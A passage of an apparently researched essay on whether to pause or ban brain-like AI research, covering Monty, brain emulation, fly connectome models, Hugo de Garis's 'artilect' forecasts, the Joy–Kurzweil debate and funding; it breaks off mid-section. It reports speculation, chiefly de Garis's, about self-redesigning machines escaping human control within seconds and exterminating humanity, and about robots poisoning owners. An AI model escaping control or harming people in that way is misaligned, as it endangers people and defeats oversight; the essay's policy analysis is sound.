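# Whether to Halt Brain-Like AI Research, and When

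## What brain-like AI research is and what a halt would stop

Brain-like AI refers to machines whose builders copy something from the brain. They may copy the rules by which it learns, the wiring of a particular nervous system, the way neurons save energy, or the living tissue itself. Some philosophers and AI researchers want to halt part of this work because they fear it will produce machines that people cannot control or machines that suffer. Others answer that a halt would come too early, sacrifice too much, or be impossible to maintain. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing which laboratories a halt would close, and the four lines of research have little in common besides the name.

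### What each line of research copies

People quickly learn the shape of a mug by moving their eyes or fingers over it, without forgetting the shape of a spoon. Some researchers want to reproduce the procedure behind this ability in software without copying the brain's cells. Monty, a program from the Thousand Brains Project, is one attempt. It is based on a theory that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column, and that each column learns models of whole objects through movement.

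*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty on a standard set of household objects. A sensor that sees only a small patch moves over the object. At each stop, a "learning module", the software counterpart of a column, stores what the sensor detects and where, in a coordinate frame fixed to the object. The finished model is a set of these points. To recognise an object later, the module holds many hypotheses about its identity and orientation. After each movement, it compares each hypothesis's prediction with what the sensor detects and raises or lowers that hypothesis's score. Storing a point takes a single step and does not change the other models. The designers liken this to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. They make no claim to biological realism below that level, and Monty's object models contain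 no simulated neurons.

The plan starts with household objects, but *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes modules of the same design that would model things in any sensory modality and at any level of abstraction. A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a general intelligence whose learning algorithms work like the brain's, without copying any particular person. Nobody has built one, and Steven Byrnes, whose series of posts on their safety begins with *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, calls them hypothetical.

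Whole brain emulation aims instead for a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in the living animal. Second, after the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders then trace the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Making such maps is called connectomics. Third, modellers turn the map and the recordings into a running program.

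Work on the fruit fly shows how far this research has got. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes how Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, and others modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons and checked the model against the circuits that real flies use for feeding and grooming. The model copies a fly's wiring but simplifies each neuron. Models of this kind mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. It is unclear whether a faithful emulation can omit this, since Zanichelli and his co-authors, some of whom build these models, concede that the field does not know which biological details are needed. The fly model is at best a partial brain emulation, a program or method that captures some of what makes brains capable, but not a whole brain.

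Neuromorphic hardware computes in a way modeled on neurons, usually to save power. On Intel's research chip Loihi, for instance, artificial neurons stay inactive until they have a brief pulse to send, and memory sits next to the circuits that use it, so the chip wastes little energy moving data. The chip doesn't contain anyone's connectome or a particular theory of how brains think, and engineers can run algorithms on it that draw very little on neuroscience.

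Organoid computing uses living brain cells instead of copying them in software. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University described Brainoware, an organoid on an array of electrodes. The group fed speech recordings into the tissue as patterns of electrical pulses, and ordinary software learned to distinguish the speakers by the tissue's responses. The neurons are real, but the organoid has no body or sense organs and lacks the large-scale organisation of a developed brain.

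### Language models and two misleading words

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, also use "neural networks", and the shared term causes much confusion. In a language model, the network is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, or weights, which start out random. Training compares the model's guess at the next word in a text with the actual next word, then sends the error back through the network to correct the weights, a method called backpropagation. Schons, a physician who led the work on the emulation report, writes that such networks "have very little in common with actual brain tissue". A language model scores lowest in every column of his scale of biological accuracy because it has one type of unit, no wiring data from any brain and no chemical modulators. Leadholm's team adds that attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several facts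 of neurobiology, though the team is promoting a rival method and has a reason to stress this.

The emulation researchers distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary may imitate her style and opinions very well. But the diary holds too little information to reconstruct her brain, so if someone asks the model about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

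A rule that halted "neural networks" would stop ChatGPT but might well miss Monty, which stores its knowledge of a mug as points in space.

"Neuromorphic" is even more ambiguous. Chip designers use it for hardware such as Loihi. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) uses "neuromorphic AGI" for an intelligence that borrows key features of the brain's architecture, and its only hardware requirement is that there be enough of it. Monty running on an ordinary processor fits Eth's sense but not the chip designers', while Loihi running a routine optimisation program fits the chip designers' sense but not Eth's. A law against "neuromorphic AI" that didn't say which meaning it used would leave people doing either kind of work unsure whether it applied to them.

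### What a halt has to specify

The words for stopping also differ in meaning. A pause is a temporary halt with an end date or an end condition, and a single laboratory can pause on its own. A moratorium is a pause that a whole field agrees to or that an authority imposes on it. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end.

Any of these leaves four choices open.

- Which activities must stop? Recording from live animals, mapping dead tissue, writing models, publishing results and selling products are separate acts, and a halt could cover one and leave the rest.
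- Who has to obey? A public funder can bind the people it pays by closing a grant programme. Private companies take legislation, and other countries take a treaty.
- What starts it? A halt can begin on a date or at an event. If the event were the first complete connectome of a mammal, the halt would stop nobody yet: Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, and that current efforts aim at 2 to 3 per cent of the whole.
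- What ends it? This can be a date, a vote or a finding that the work is safe. A condition that no one could ever meet turns a pause into a ban, whatever its sponsors call it.

Who loses their work depends mostly on which activity is halted. If a government halted connectome mapping, microscopists would stop slicing brain tissue and proofreaders would stop tracing neurons. These people are easy to find because they need expensive microscopes and steady funding; the recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 for each neuron they reconstructed. Many of them want to learn how perception and memory arise from circuits, or to find a quicker way to test treatments for brain disease, and have no wish to build AI. The Monty team would hardly be affected, since they work from a published theory of the cortex and need computers and household objects.

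If the government instead halted research on learning algorithms taken from the brain, the Monty team would have to stop, but the microscopists could carry on. It is unclear whether the people who model the fly would have to stop, because a program with a fly's wiring may not count as a learning algorithm. Neither halt would withdraw what is already public, including several fly connectomes and Monty's code, which its licence lets anyone copy.

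The two activities help each other to some extent. Eth argues that emulation needs more detailed knowledge while brain-inspired AGI needs more conceptual understanding, but warns that technology for one will often advance the other. A halt on mapping would therefore probably slow algorithm research a little by removing one source of ideas, though no one knows by how much.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that the total including neighbouring fields is probably below 5,000. A community of that size is easy to stop but may be slow to rebuild, so a pause of a few years could do more lasting damage than intended.

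### Acting early or waiting for evidence

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a society can easily control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two reasons for the early ignorance: a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people deploy it at scale and build their habits and businesses around it.

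Brain emulation, with its few hundred specialists, looks like a clear case of the early stage in Collingridge's dilemma. Those who want a halt now can therefore cite the dilemma to argue that a halt will never again be this easy, while those who oppose one can cite it to argue that nobody has yet seen the harm.

His own advice was to make decisions that people can correct afterwards. The methods Genus and Stirling list include keeping a range of technical options open, managing entrenchment and preferring many small units to a few large ones. By that standard, a pause with a review date is better than a ban. But the advice assumes that a society survives its mistakes long enough to correct them. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) rejects this assumption for dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple its future, and lists the futility of trial and error among their defining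 features. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether brain-like AI is one of those dangers.

Bostrom also proposed a middle course between halting everything and halting nothing, called differential technology development. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before new biological weapons, for example. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) added substitutes to the protective side, meaning safer technologies that do the same job as a risky one. A later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the idea. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and shift its timing. Sandbrink's group found that both are "sometimes viable".

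Eth applies the approach to brains. He would fund nanoscale probes that measure activity inside living neurons, because he expects them to help emulation more than brain-inspired AGI and thinks emulation is safer. If the probes instead help brain-inspired AGI more, funding them would hasten the more dangerous technology. The approach still faces Collingridge's problem of early ignorance, now for several technologies at once.

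Writers on this subject often treat whether a halt would be right and whether it would happen as the same question. Whether it would be right depends on the harms it prevents, the benefits it gives up and what people would build instead. On whether it would happen, Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, had claimed in 2001 that such machines would be too useful to suppress. Even if both are correct, that does not make a halt a bad idea, just as the small size of the emulation field does not make a halt there a good one. But compliance does affect whether a halt is right. If only the scrupulous obey, the work passes to people who take less care, and a halt that would have been right if everyone kept to it may do harm.

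## De Garis's argument that artificial brains would be too useful to stop

Hugo de Garis was building an artificial brain when he claimed that such machines would be too useful to suppress. In February 2001 he headed the Brain Builder Group at Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels. He also believed that later machines of the same kind could lead to a war that would kill billions. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) he therefore asked whether work on artificial brains should stop now, and answered, "I think not."

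1. Computers will keep improving until, some time this century, people can build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He calls such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect.
2. Long before then, brain-based computers will clean the house, teach the children and help experts make decisions.
3. They will do most of the work and so create great wealth for the whole planet.
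4. For "the next 30 years or so" they will therefore be too useful for anyone to suppress.
5. Economic and military pressure to build better ones will be so strong that artilects are probably inevitable.
6. Advanced artilects might one day decide to exterminate humanity.

De Garis expected people to split over that last risk. "Cosmists" would want artilects anyway, as the next step in evolution. "Terrans" would refuse the risk and eventually kill Cosmists to prevent it. He got his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which is weak evidence for the size of a future war. *Hugo de Garis*, an admiring profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, rejects this part of his thinking and expects any new world war to be about religion, money and national pride.

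De Garis belonged to both camps. He wrote that never building artilects would be a worse tragedy than the extinction of humanity, but he also wanted to warn the public while people could still "nip the rise of the 21st century artilect in the bud". It is hard to see when the public would do this if the machines are too useful to stop for 30 years and probably inevitable after that.

### From soldier robots to household robots

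De Garis had reached much the same gloomy view in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), written in May 1989, but there he argued from military rivalry and did not mention useful household machines. Each power would fear that the other was building smarter soldier robots, and no world state was likely to exist within 20 to 50 years to enforce a ban. He considered a ban, "or at least a moratorium", and asked whether it should last for ever. He also hoped that the artilect question would push countries to set up a skeleton world government. The abstract of *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) ends with a plea for a world conference on the subject.

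By 1997 De Garis hoped to work on household cleaning robots and foresaw a trillion-dollar industry within 20 years. In 2001 he cited such products as a reason not to stop the research. He made the argument more fully in his book draft *The Artilect War* (2001), where he predicted that robots would take over boring, dirty and dangerous jobs during the next 30 to 40 years. He wrote that stopping now would be "premature", but that humanity should be ready to decide whether to stop once the machines threaten to become much smarter than humans.

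In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, which shares its title with his book, de Garis put more weight on momentum. He argued that once artificial brains and intelligent robots are the world's largest industries, it will be very difficult to stop their growth. Military momentum will be even greater, he argued, because China and the United States cannot let each other get ahead. But he also argued that the Terrans must strike before artilects exist, because they will lose if they wait. This is hard to reconcile with his 2001 advice to carry on and decide later.

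The 2008 paper also gives the arithmetic behind his claim that artilects would be godlike. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at most about 10 times a second, so the brain processes roughly 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second. By his estimate, a hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, making it 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times faster than the brain.

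This compares switching speeds, and he admitted that speed is not intelligence. He noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits. If he was right, a halt on brain-like research would have held back that knowledge, so it is a more promising way to stop artilects than his talk of inevitability suggests.

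### Will not stop, should not stop

De Garis asked whether the work should stop and replied that nobody would be able to suppress it, which doesn't settle whether anyone should try. If "too useful" means instead that the benefits are too large to give up, he does offer a reason to continue, but he would have to weigh clean houses and greater wealth against the billions of deaths he predicts, which the essay doesn't do. The book does better, recommending that people take the benefits for a few decades, discuss the danger in the meantime and decide before artilects arrive. This plan is sensible if people can still stop at the end of those decades.

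The book also gives several reasons to think the research can't be stopped. By then the world economy will depend on smart machines, and neither the heads of the industry nor the politicians responsible for jobs will agree to a ban unless pushed hard. In de Garis's example, if Japan obeys a ban while Korea or China does not, it loses sales and its standard of living falls, so it may have no choice but to resist. And if people can one day build artilects in a basement with little equipment, democracies will have to behave more like police states to enforce the ban.

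This is the Collingridge dilemma again, with the industry's growth making control harder. In 2001 nobody owned a household robot with an artificial brain, so de Garis was arguing from expected benefits, and a halt would have taken away nothing the public already had. He forecast that thirty years later the benefits would be real and almost every family would have something to lose. If the technology's usefulness is enough to prevent a halt at the start of that period, it should prevent one more easily at the end.

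De Garis did expect a ban eventually, so on his account usefulness delays it until people are frightened enough. He imagined a household robot poisoning its owners, soldier robots getting out of control, or machines disrupting the stock market so badly that millions lost their jobs. After enough such incidents, the public would turn on the industry, and the United Nations would try to prohibit machines above a safe level of intelligence.

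De Garis's case for waiting therefore depends on a disaster bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. He thought this likely because he assumed that neuroscientists would work out the brain piece by piece, and that machines would become threatening some time before they became unbeatable. "I may be wrong about this," he added. If a few pieces turned out to be enough, artilects could escape human control in seconds and the debate would be irrelevant. The main attraction of an early halt is that it protects people if his assumption is false.

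Companies would fight a limit on machine intelligence even if it let families keep the robots they had. In the book, people scrap their robots every few years because the new models talk better. A limit would take away the next model, which the companies are counting on.

Military rivalry is the stronger half of de Garis's case because it doesn't depend on satisfying customers. It requires only two powers that can't check on each other. In 1990 he assumed that only a world state could enforce a ban. States have kept some arms treaties without one, though inspectors may find a laboratory full of computers much harder to judge than a missile silo.

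De Garis also had a stake in whether the research continued. The Brussels government had awarded him about a million dollars for an artificial brain to control a small robot. When a reader warned him that his horror stories might provoke a ban on his own research, he replied that he would yield to public opinion enough for the work to continue. His stake is a reason not to accept on his authority that a halt would be "premature", though it doesn't refute him.

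### What became of his artificial brains

His project at Starlab ended within months of the essay, and no government had to ban it.

De Garis's project used a computer called the CAM-Brain Machine, which evolved small neural networks in programmable chips. The machine generated random circuits and scored each one on a task, such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. It copied the best circuits with small random changes, scored the copies and repeated the cycle many times. With this method, called a genetic algorithm, the machine could produce a module of about 1,000 artificial neurons in a few seconds. Designers would then connect up to 64,000 modules by hand to form a brain. In Times Higher Education, de Garis promised that this brain would control a robot kitten called "Robokitty".

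*Guinness World Records* listed the machine in 2001 as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons, according to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, an article about the American firm that built it. That was the number of neurons the machine could hold, and De Garis conceded in his book that the brain had yet to be designed and that he had none to show people. According to the profile on Goertzel's site, a deeper limit was that the user had to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs, and much of what brains learn, such as how to deal with other people, doesn't come in that form.

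*The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) gives de Garis's account of how his machine was shut down. It kept cutting off the power in Starlab's old building. The chief executive, who de Garis thought had decided it was a dud, did not pay the full price. The engineer who had designed the hardware then switched it off over the internet, and Starlab went bankrupt. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. This is one side of a bitter quarrel, but nobody involved seems to have found the machine too useful to stop.

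The project could have ended even earlier, because the manufacturer of its special chips took them off the market during construction and the builder struggled to get the remaining stock. De Garis moved to Utah State University and later to Xiamen University in China, where he announced the China-Brain Project. It had 3 million yuan over four years from 2008 to build a brain of 15,000 modules, less than a quarter of the number he had planned in Brussels. He retired in 2010, according to Singularity Weblog.

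### His forecasts against the record

De Garis made forecasts precise enough to check. The earliest forecasts in the table are his, from *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1997 seminar abstract from his years at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001 | 1997 abstract, de Garis | Missed. The machine could hold about 75 million, and he had not designed the brain. |
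| A robot kitten built by the end of 1997, with its brain modules to follow in 1998 | 1997 abstract, de Garis | Missed. In early 2001 he still had no artificial brain to control one. |
| A billion neurons in the next brain, in about four years | 2001 essay, de Garis | Missed by his group. In 2002 he was still looking for money for a second machine. |
| Machines that clean the house | 2001 essay, de Garis | Partly right. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but robots that clean a whole house are not. |
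| Machines that teach the children | 2001 essay, de Garis | Partly right. Many pupils use chatbots as tutors, but human teachers still run the schools. |
| Machines that help experts make decisions | 2001 essay, de Garis | Right. Programmers, lawyers and scientists consult language models. |
| Hundreds of trillions of dollars a year spent on brain-based computing within 10 to 20 years | 2001 essay, de Garis | Impossible. This is more than the output of the whole world. |
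| A brain-building industry worth about a trillion dollars a year in 20 years | 2001 book, de Garis | Missed. No brain-based industry of that size existed in 2021. |

The essay's worst forecast is its market estimate of "hundreds of trillions" of dollars. World output was a little over $30 trillion in 2001 and just under $100 trillion in 2021, so even $200 trillion, the lowest figure that phrase allows, is twice everything the world produced in 2021. The estimate may have been a slip, since the book of the same year puts the industry at about a trillion. Either way, it can't support the essay's claim that the economic pressure will be enormous.

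De Garis was much better at predicting what people would want from intelligent machines than when he could build them. That should count somewhat in his favour, because his argument about usefulness depends only on the demand being real. The argument leaves open who would meet that demand.

### Whether language models count

The machines that now tutor children and advise experts are mostly language models. Whether they show that de Garis was right depends on what he meant by "brain-based".

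If de Garis's machines counted as artificial brains, language models such as ChatGPT arguably do too, despite lacking biological detail. The artificial neurons he described from his doctoral work add up incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight, which is also the basic operation in a language model. His later modules were even simpler, so that they would fit on a chip. The genetic algorithm he used is no closer to the way a child learns than backpropagation, the method that trains language models.

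De Garis expected tiny new instruments to show neuroscientists how brain circuits work, and engineers to put each discovery into the next artificial brain. The companies behind language models instead trained them on huge collections of text. He therefore deserves some credit for foreseeing the demand for useful AI, but very little for foreseeing how it would be built.

If language models do the useful work, their users have a reason to protect language models, but not brain-like AI. Nobody loses a tutor or an adviser if a government stops people from copying the cortex. De Garis's argument then favors a halt, because the more useful language models become, the less people lose by halting brain-like AI. A defender of the research could reply that brain-like machines may one day do things language models can't, and that a halt would give this up. That may be true, but it is a hope about future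 products, as de Garis's own argument was in 2001.

The absence of a ban since 2001 does not confirm de Garis's reasoning. Governments have left brain-like research alone, as he predicted, but it has given the public so little to use that its usefulness can hardly be the reason. Most governments probably never considered a ban.

### Joy's call to give up whole fields and Kurzweil's reply

Others were already debating whether to stop when de Garis wrote. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He feared engineered diseases first, then tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, and finally robots more intelligent than people. He proposed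 "relinquishment", which meant abandoning certain fields of research before the dangerous machines existed. De Garis shared Joy's fear of such robots but wanted to carry on for 30 years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he had four objections to giving up whole fields. Patients would lose treatments for cancer and other diseases. Countries and companies that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide". Nanotechnology had no single programme to close, because it came from many separate projects that all made things smaller. And a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

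Patients would lose out from a halt on brain mapping too. The argument that stopping would be economic suicide is weaker, because it applies to a country that stops alone and much less to one whose competitors keep the same agreement. Whether research can continue in secret depends on the equipment it needs. The CAM-Brain Machine cost about half a million dollars and needed chips that one company could withdraw from sale, so it would be hard to run a secret programme with it. A program like Monty, which anyone can copy, is much easier to hide.

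Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would let a field continue but forbid specific dangerous designs. He cited a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal would make self-copying machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that someone could cut off access. He considered the response to computer viruses a modest success in managing a danger without abandoning the field. He estimated, without giving a calculation, that viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good.

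His detailed examples concerned nanotechnology, and he proposed no equivalent for artificial brains. De Garis had come close to proposing one in 1990. He accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, and said these did not worry him. He worried about machines that could redesign themselves, because their attitude to people might change with their design. A narrow rule could forbid self-redesigning machines but still allow the sale of cleaning robots and teaching machines, so the usefulness of those products would not be an argument against the rule.

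De Garis would probably have said that the rule stops too much, since he thought artilects had to evolve to improve. His own circuits also evolved, but in short runs on tasks that engineers chose, and the engineers decided what to do with the results. Anyone drafting the rule would have to decide how much of that process a machine may run itself.

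## What brain-like research can do now and who pays for it

De Garis's argument depends on there being people who would lose something they already have if the research stopped. In 2026, such people are easy to find for some kinds of brain-like research and almost absent for others. Critics most fear research that would put the brain's way of learning into machines or create artificial minds that can suffer. If these people don't depend on that research, a government could stop it without taking much away from them.

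### What the fly models do

Philip Shiu and others published their fruit fly model in *Nature* in 2024, and Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how they built it. The connectome is a table of numbers in which the entry A_ij counts the synapses, or points of contact, from neuron j to neuron i. The count is negative if neuron j inhibits its targets. To get the strength of each connection, the group multiplied the count by a single constant, w:

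strength of the connection from j to i = w × A_ij

Each model neuron adds up its inputs, and its voltage leaks away between them. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and sends signals to its neighbours. The group gave every neuron the same threshold, leakage and delay, and found w, the strength of each synapse, by trial and error. A neuron with ten synapses onto a neighbour therefore affects its voltage exactly twice as much as a neuron with five, which is unlikely in a real fly.

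To test the model, the group fed artificial signals into its sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced a single act of feeding and one of grooming. But the group had silenced most of the model brain so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model cannot reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

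Surprisingly, even this crude model works, probably in part because fly brains differ little from one another and their wiring fixes much of what they do. Learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex, as Mineault notes, so a method that works on flies may do badly on mice.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have put such a brain into a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on Shiu's, that controlled a virtual fly in a physics simulator and produced several behaviours. Shiu's map did not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries the brain's commands to the legs, so something else had to do that job. In NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body from another project, separate control programs produce the walking and grooming,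 as Schons describes in his guide. When The Decoder reported on Eon's fly, the company had released its brain model but not the part that joined brain to body. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from a separately designed or trained controller.

A map from September 2026 includes the missing wiring in the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to trace a signal from the eye to the leg through real connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain both work at Google, which spent a decade on the project with a team led by the Janelia Research Campus.

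Within two weeks people were posting videos of a virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Other virtual flies played Doom, steered a robot or traded cryptocurrency, and one Reddit user worried that somebody was torturing them. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it had overlearned one track, failed on others and made little use of visual input. Other makers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself, so the training could account for most of the skill. Scrambling the connectome and training again would be a good test. If the scrambled version played just as well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing.

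Mineault also points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. He adds that the virtual flies are not conscious, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and his evidence is much better on whether they are copies of real flies.

Neuroscientists would defend this work because a model that predicts which neurons control feeding saves them months of lab work. The public would lose little from a halt beyond some entertaining videos, whereas de Garis expected households to depend on the technology. The work also includes little of the research that people fear, since a fly model that can't learn reveals little about how to build a machine that learns.

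### What a faithful emulation still lacks

In his guide, Schons sets a lower bar for a faithful emulation: a verified wiring diagram, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, detailed neurons, interacting chemical signals, millisecond timing and a virtual body. No existing model has all of these, and modellers lack data above all.

Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and modellers need recordings from living animals to set them. Researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and half of those in the worm *C. elegans*, but only 2 per cent in a mouse and 1 per cent in a fruit fly. The worm has only 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, so sceptics often ask why nobody has built a convincing digital worm. Schons answers that a crawling worm twists too much for the tracking software, and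 that recordings from freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons. This explains the delay, but it also supports the sceptics' point that a complete wiring diagram has not been enough, even after forty years.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

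Schons's figures show how far recording has to go. The best optical methods follow about a million cells at 20 readings a second, or 20 million readings a second in all. To read every neuron 200 times a second would take:

- Mouse: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion readings a second, or 700 times today's rate
- Human: 86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion readings a second, or 860,000 times today's rate

Mapping is improving much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to proofread, and might take 17 years. Since then researchers have learned to swell brain tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio tags neurons with combinations of proteins so that each appears in its own colour.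 According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER software cuts proofreading about 80-fold.

He now thinks a mouse brain map is possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one will cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure seems safer, because even Wellcome's proofreading estimate divided by 80 is about $90 million to $260 million, not including the cost of imaging.

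Schons also estimates when working emulations could follow.

| Emulation | Cost | Date | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within 3 to 8 years | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic and says they depend on success with a smaller brain. With the overruns, a human emulation could arrive as late as the 2090s and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. That is more than the table gives for the whole emulation, so he must be expecting prices to fall further.

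The date for a mouse emulation has a similar problem. Schons warns in his guide that robust whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if at all. Anyone building a mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which he admits is speculative. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks very unlikely to succeed.

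Large projects in this field have disappointed before. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for ten years and goals related to those of an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent brain. Schons, who is sympathetic, concedes that several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

Even his human model would not be a whole brain emulation in the strict sense. He expects the first such models to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a person without having any particular person's memories.

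If governments banned human emulation now, no one would lose a working product, because none exists yet. The ban probably wouldn't make anyone safer for decades either, unless partial copies of a brain prove dangerous long before a complete one exists.

### Who pays for brain maps

Much of the money for brain mapping comes from governments and charities. Schons and his colleagues estimate that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of neuroscience. One of its programmes aims to build the infrastructure for a complete map of a mouse brain by 2033.

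The public case for this spending is largely medical. Januszewski and Jain hope that brain maps will one day help with Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia, but they name no treatment that has come from a connectome. Patients who defended mapping today could point only to hoped-for treatments. Biologists already have more to lose from a halt, since three companion papers published with the male fly map used it to study vision, taste and social behaviour.

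The medical hope depends on mapping, and some of the same maps are useful for AI. The clearest case is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a US intelligence programme that recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, then reconstructed their wiring. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) reports 120,000 reconstructed cells, and the McGovern Institute (2025) reports more than half a billion synapses. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says the results will likely also inform AI models.

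A smaller map from September 2026 comes even closer to what critics fear. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, in a circuit that predicts sensory signals. The team combined the wiring with other evidence to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The paper would greatly interest anyone who wants to copy the brain's learning rules, and might also interest doctors who study disorders of the same circuits in people.

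Researchers who map brains for medicine and those who do it for AI use the same methods and the same microscopes, so a rule that allowed mapping for medicine but banned it for AI would require regulators to judge researchers' intentions. Restricting what people build from the maps would be easier, but by then the knowledge would be public.

### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

The startup Flourish openly aims to find the brain's "core algorithm", a basic method of computing that its founders think the brain uses, and to reproduce it in AI. In June 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported the same valuation from the funding talks in April. According to AlleyWatch (2026), the investment firm Lux Capital and Alphabet's fund GV led the round. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup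 Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that about a fifth of the money came from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

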